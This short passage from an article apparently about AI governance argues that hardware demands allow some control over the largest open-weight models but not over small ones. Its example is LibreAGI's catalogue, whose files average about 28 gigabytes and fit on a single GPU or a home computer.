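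The hardware needed to run the largest open models allows some control over their use. A trillion weights at two bytes each would fill the memory of 25 Nvidia H100s, so most people would have to rent the chips, and a cloud company could refuse to run a model banned by law. This would not work for small models. The files in LibreAGI's catalogue average about 28 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a single H100 or a well-equipped home computer, and the entire archive would fit on one pocket-sized drive. A government or developer can control who gets the weights of models like these only before publication.
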